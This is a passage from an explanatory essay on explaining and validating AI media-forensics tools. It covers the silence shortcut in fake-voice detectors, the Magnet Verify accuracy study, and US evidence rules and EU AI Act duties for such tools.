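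Examiners also have to state exactly what they have found. *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* distinguishes a file's integrity from its authenticity. A hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, can confirm that a copy is identical to the original, but it can't show whether the original was assembled from several photographs. An unaltered video also doesn't prove that the events in it were real. *Best Practices for Digital Video Authentication*, from SWGDE, an American working group on digital evidence, gives the example of a camera original that shows a scripted scene.

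### Explaining a result and validating a tool

Suppose a detector gives a disputed recording a score of 0.93 for "fake", and an attribution highlights the first half-second. If the attribution is faithful, it explains only this result. To validate the detector, a laboratory would run it on many recordings of known origin and count the mistakes. If the detector labelled 6 of 300 genuine recordings fake, its false-alarm rate would be about 2% for recordings of that kind. This rate can't be calculated from attributions, and a detector can have a low, well-measured error rate even if nobody can explain its outputs.

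Bollé's *Evaluating Results from Automated Systems in Forensic Science* describes three levels of evaluation. The first is whether a system's performance suits the question and data at hand. Explanations can help a laboratory choose the test data for this level. If the highlighted half-second is silent, for example, the test should include recordings that start with speech. The examiner can also run an intervention test by cutting the silence from a copy of the disputed recording. If the label changes, the examiner has to justify treating silence as evidence of a fake.

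### Silence as a sign of real speech

Silence separated real from fake speech in ASVspoof 2019, a widely used collection of genuine recordings and computer-generated imitations. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that the genuine recordings tended to have much longer silences at the beginning and end. Speech synthesisers usually produce no such silence, and their developers often trim it from the training data.

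The team measured performance with the equal error rate, which is the share of fake recordings the detector accepts when its threshold is set so that it rejects the same share of genuine ones. Random guessing gives 50%. A small neural network given only the length of the opening silence had an equal error rate of 15.1%.

Müller and colleagues then trained three stronger models on the sound itself. They used whole recordings, random pieces lasting 2.4 seconds, or recordings without the silence at either end. These are the equal error rates on the main test set:

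| Model | Whole recordings | Random pieces | Silence trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5.9% | 24.7% | 27.2% |
| CNN-GRU | 7.5% | 20.0% | 26.3% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 19.1% | 27.3% |

Without reliable access to the silence, all three models did worse than the network given only the silence's length. They struggled mostly with fakes made by software not represented in the training data. On a second test set, whose fakes came from the same software as those in the training data, the CNN-GRU model's error rate was only 0.7% after trimming. Apparently, the models could recognise familiar software from other evidence, but the silence helped them detect fakes from new software.

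In another experiment, the team trained an LSTM on whole recordings and trimmed only the test recordings. This resembles a forensic case in which an examiner receives a clip cut from a longer recording. The LSTM's equal error rate rose from 7.4% to 35.3%, though part of the rise may have come from the unfamiliar input, as in the tests with zeroed network addresses. The equal error rate of RawNet2, an official baseline for the 2021 ASVspoof competition, rose from 3.6% to 15.5% when the team removed the silence before training.

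Müller and colleagues regard some uses of silence as legitimate. A silent passage contains faint background noise and traces of the microphone, which a synthesiser may fail to imitate. Its length is much less reliable, since anyone can add a second of silence to a fake. Trimming the silence removes both the noise and the length, so these experiments don't show how much the stronger models used each. An attribution that highlighted the silence wouldn't show this either, because it marks a place in the recording but doesn't identify which property mattered there. A better test would give real and fake recordings silences of equal length and leave the background noise unchanged.

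The researchers found this shortcut by noticing an irregularity in the data, without using an explanation method. The error rates are for models from 2021 and don't show how well current detectors perform.

### Newer checks on media detectors

Researchers have since made such checks more systematic. The 2026 framework for diagnosing shortcuts in fake-voice detectors, described earlier, alters suspected artefacts one at a time. For video, *Advancing reliable synthetic video detection* (2026) describes a competition in which 12 teams made more than 600 submissions in 90 days without access to the test videos. Hiding the videos prevents developers from training on them, but a detector that relies on a shortcut can still score well, as it can on a random split. The teams averaged more than 50 submissions each, so if they received a score every time, they could have adapted their detectors to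 the test.

Ronin4n6 Labs' *Scientific Foundation Gap Analysis for AI‑Generated Video Detection* (April 2026) concluded that current methods do not yet meet the standards for forensic use. That judgement concerns the scientific basis of the whole approach, so a persuasive explanation of one result would not refute it.

*Digital Forensic AI You Can Explain* applies explanations to a different task, identifying which camera recorded a video. The explanations are meant to let examiners check whether a model's decisions follow the intended logic or depend on the video's content. If one camera's training videos all show the same office, a model could recognise the office and ignore the traces that the camera leaves. It would then attribute another camera's video of that office to the first camera. An examiner could test for this by filming the office with several cameras.

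### Proposals and demonstrations in digital forensics

Much of the early work on explanations in digital forensics consists of proposals. Solanke (2022) examined objections to "closed-box" models in evidence extraction, reviewed the goals and methods of explanation, and made recommendations. Hall, Sakzad and Choo call their 2022 article, *Explainable artificial intelligence for digital forensics*, an "opinion letter". It discusses how explanations could help examiners decide what to examine first and how to analyse it. Neither work is evidence that explanations make examiners' conclusions more accurate.

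In *A proof of concept implementation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Hall, Sakzad and Minagar used 23 virtual hard disks made for research. Unlike with real disks, the researchers know what is on them and can check a model's answers. But 23 disks are too few to estimate a low error rate, and disks made by one team may share artefacts that a suspect's computer would not have.

*Towards a unified XAI-based framework for digital forensic investigations* (Khalid, Iqbal and Fung, 2024) proposed a general framework and applied LIME and SHAP to UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of network attacks. This shows that an investigator can produce explanations as part of a forensic procedure, but not that those explanations are faithful. The measurements of faithfulness on security models gave conflicting results.

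### The Magnet Verify study

In October 2026, Magnet Forensics, which sells software to investigators, announced a peer-reviewed study in the *Journal of Forensic Sciences* of its own product, Magnet Verify. The product runs a series of tests on a photo or video file. The tests cover, for example, the file's internal structure, which differs between camera models and editing programs, and signs that someone changed the recorded date. An "AI expert system" then turns the results into a short conclusion. Magnet Forensics' *Making media authentication easier to understand with automated analysis* gives the example of "strong support" that a file is not a camera original, and "support" that the video editor CapCut last encoded it.

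The study compared the expert system with people who interpreted media authentication data. Twenty trained examiners assessed 14 video files, according to the company's announcement, published by Forensic Focus as *Magnet Forensics Launches Magnet AI Research Lab To Provide Peer-Backed Evidence* (2026). The files included camera originals, edited videos, social media content, AI-generated videos and some that the researchers had designed to be difficult. The researchers knew the origin of every file and checked the examiners' opinions and the system's conclusions against it.

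Magnet Forensics' *Evaluating the use of a novel expert system* reports that the system performs "22% better than a human". That could mean 22 percentage points or 22% of the examiners' accuracy. If the examiners were right 70% of the time, the system would be right 92% of the time if the figure means percentage points, and about 85% if it means a share of their accuracy. A court would also want to know how often the system called an original file edited and how often it missed an edit, since these mistakes harm different people.

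Twenty examiners can give 280 opinions on 14 files, but Magnet describes the system as always giving the same result for the same file, so it contributes only 14 results. Even a perfect score would leave much uncertainty, because a system that gives the wrong result for 19% of comparable files would still get all 14 right in a random sample about 5% of the time. The files were also not a random sample of casework.

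Magnet built the system, sells it and conducted the study. Brandon Epstein, a specialist at the company, and Bertram Lyons presented work with almost the same title at a 2026 conference, according to the AAFS programme. Peer review checks the methods and reasoning, but replication by a laboratory with no stake in the product would be stronger evidence.

The design measures the accuracy of conclusions and does not test explanations. Magnet does explain its results by letting users trace each one to the tests and the decision tree behind it. If the system follows that tree, the trace shows the actual route to the conclusion, unlike a surrogate tree. The rules in the tree could still be wrong, for instance if a new phone model stores original videos in a way that the rules classify as edited. To find out whether the traces help, researchers could give examiners some wrong conclusions with their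 traces and count how many the examiners reject, much as Bono did with the phishing agent.

### What American courts require of an expert

Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in federal courts. The party that offers an expert has to show that, more likely than not:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
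- it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

Judges often assess reliability using factors from *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. Magnet Forensics' *Evaluating the use of AI in digital evidence and courtroom admissibility* lists five: whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has been published and peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and how widely the relevant scientific community accepts it.

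None of these factors is an explanation of an individual output. A laboratory can test a completely opaque detector by running it on recordings of known origin and counting its errors, so Magnet goes too far in arguing that an algorithm must be explainable before anyone can determine whether it has been tested. However, testers who don't know what a detector uses may choose the wrong recordings. A laboratory that tested the LSTM only on whole recordings from ASVspoof would have reported an error rate of about 7%, but the rate for trimmed recordings was 35%.

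An expert also has to answer questions about how the method applies to the case. Kennedys' *86% fake*, an opinion from a law firm, argues that a tool probably doesn't belong in court if an expert can't explain in plain language how it reached its conclusion. This is stricter than the wording of Rule 702. SWGDE advises image examiners to acknowledge the limitations of their statistical models, or the absence of a suitable model, when they give opinions in legal proceedings. Courts can weigh such limitations only if they know a model was used, and Ronin4n6 Labs' *Machine Learning as Forensic Evidence in Court* found that courts rarely receive the information they need to evaluate one.

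Some state courts use the older *Frye* standard, which requires that specialists generally accept a technique. In *State of Washington v. Puloka* (2024), the defence offered a video it had enhanced with AI. Ronin4n6 Labs' *Unpacking Multimedia Forensic Standards* reports that the software had added pixels and altered details by a proprietary method, and that the state's expert considered the process impossible to reproduce by forensic standards. The judge excluded the video because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the technique. The software's opacity contributed to the problem, but a good explanation would not by itself have made the technique generally accepted or removed the added pixels.

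### The stalled proposal for machine-generated evidence

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so a party might try to avoid it by offering a machine's output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 is meant to prevent this. As quoted by Law360, it would admit such output only if the output meets Rule 702's four requirements, with an exception for "basic scientific instruments". It would require reliability but does not mention explanations.

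The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), which drafts changes to the federal rules, listed the proposal as open for public comment in its December report. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it, with the Justice Department dissenting, and that comments closed in February 2026. The American Bar Association opposed the rule as redundant, arguing that the existing rules for experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis. Another objection, in testimony published for the committee's January hearing (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026), was that Rule 702 is worded for human experts, so every reader would have to translate it for "machines, models and algorithms". For example, a model has no opinion to defend under questioning, and its "facts or data" could mean the disputed recording,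 the training data or both.

In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned a smaller conference on the draft for the autumn. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project.

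Experts who rely on AI tools already have to show that the tools are reliable, so the delay matters most for other witnesses. Law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator (abstract posted in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). Any fluent reason ChatGPT could add would have the same weaknesses as other written explanations from language models.

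### European duties for evidence tools

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring explanations. Annex III classes as high-risk any AI system intended to help law enforcement authorities evaluate the reliability of evidence when they investigate or prosecute crimes. A fake-voice detector that police use to decide whether to trust a recording appears to fit this description, while the same detector in a newsroom would not.

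Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, where applicable, what the system can provide to help explain its output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the developer must declare in the instructions. An amendment has postponed these duties for evidence tools until 2 December 2027.

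Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation if an authority uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that has legal effects on them and that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, although EU or national law can restrict this right. A prosecutor might meet this requirement by stating that a detector labelled a recording fake and describing how that label affected the charge. The article does not specifically require an attribution showing which part of the recording produced the label, or a test of its faithfulness.
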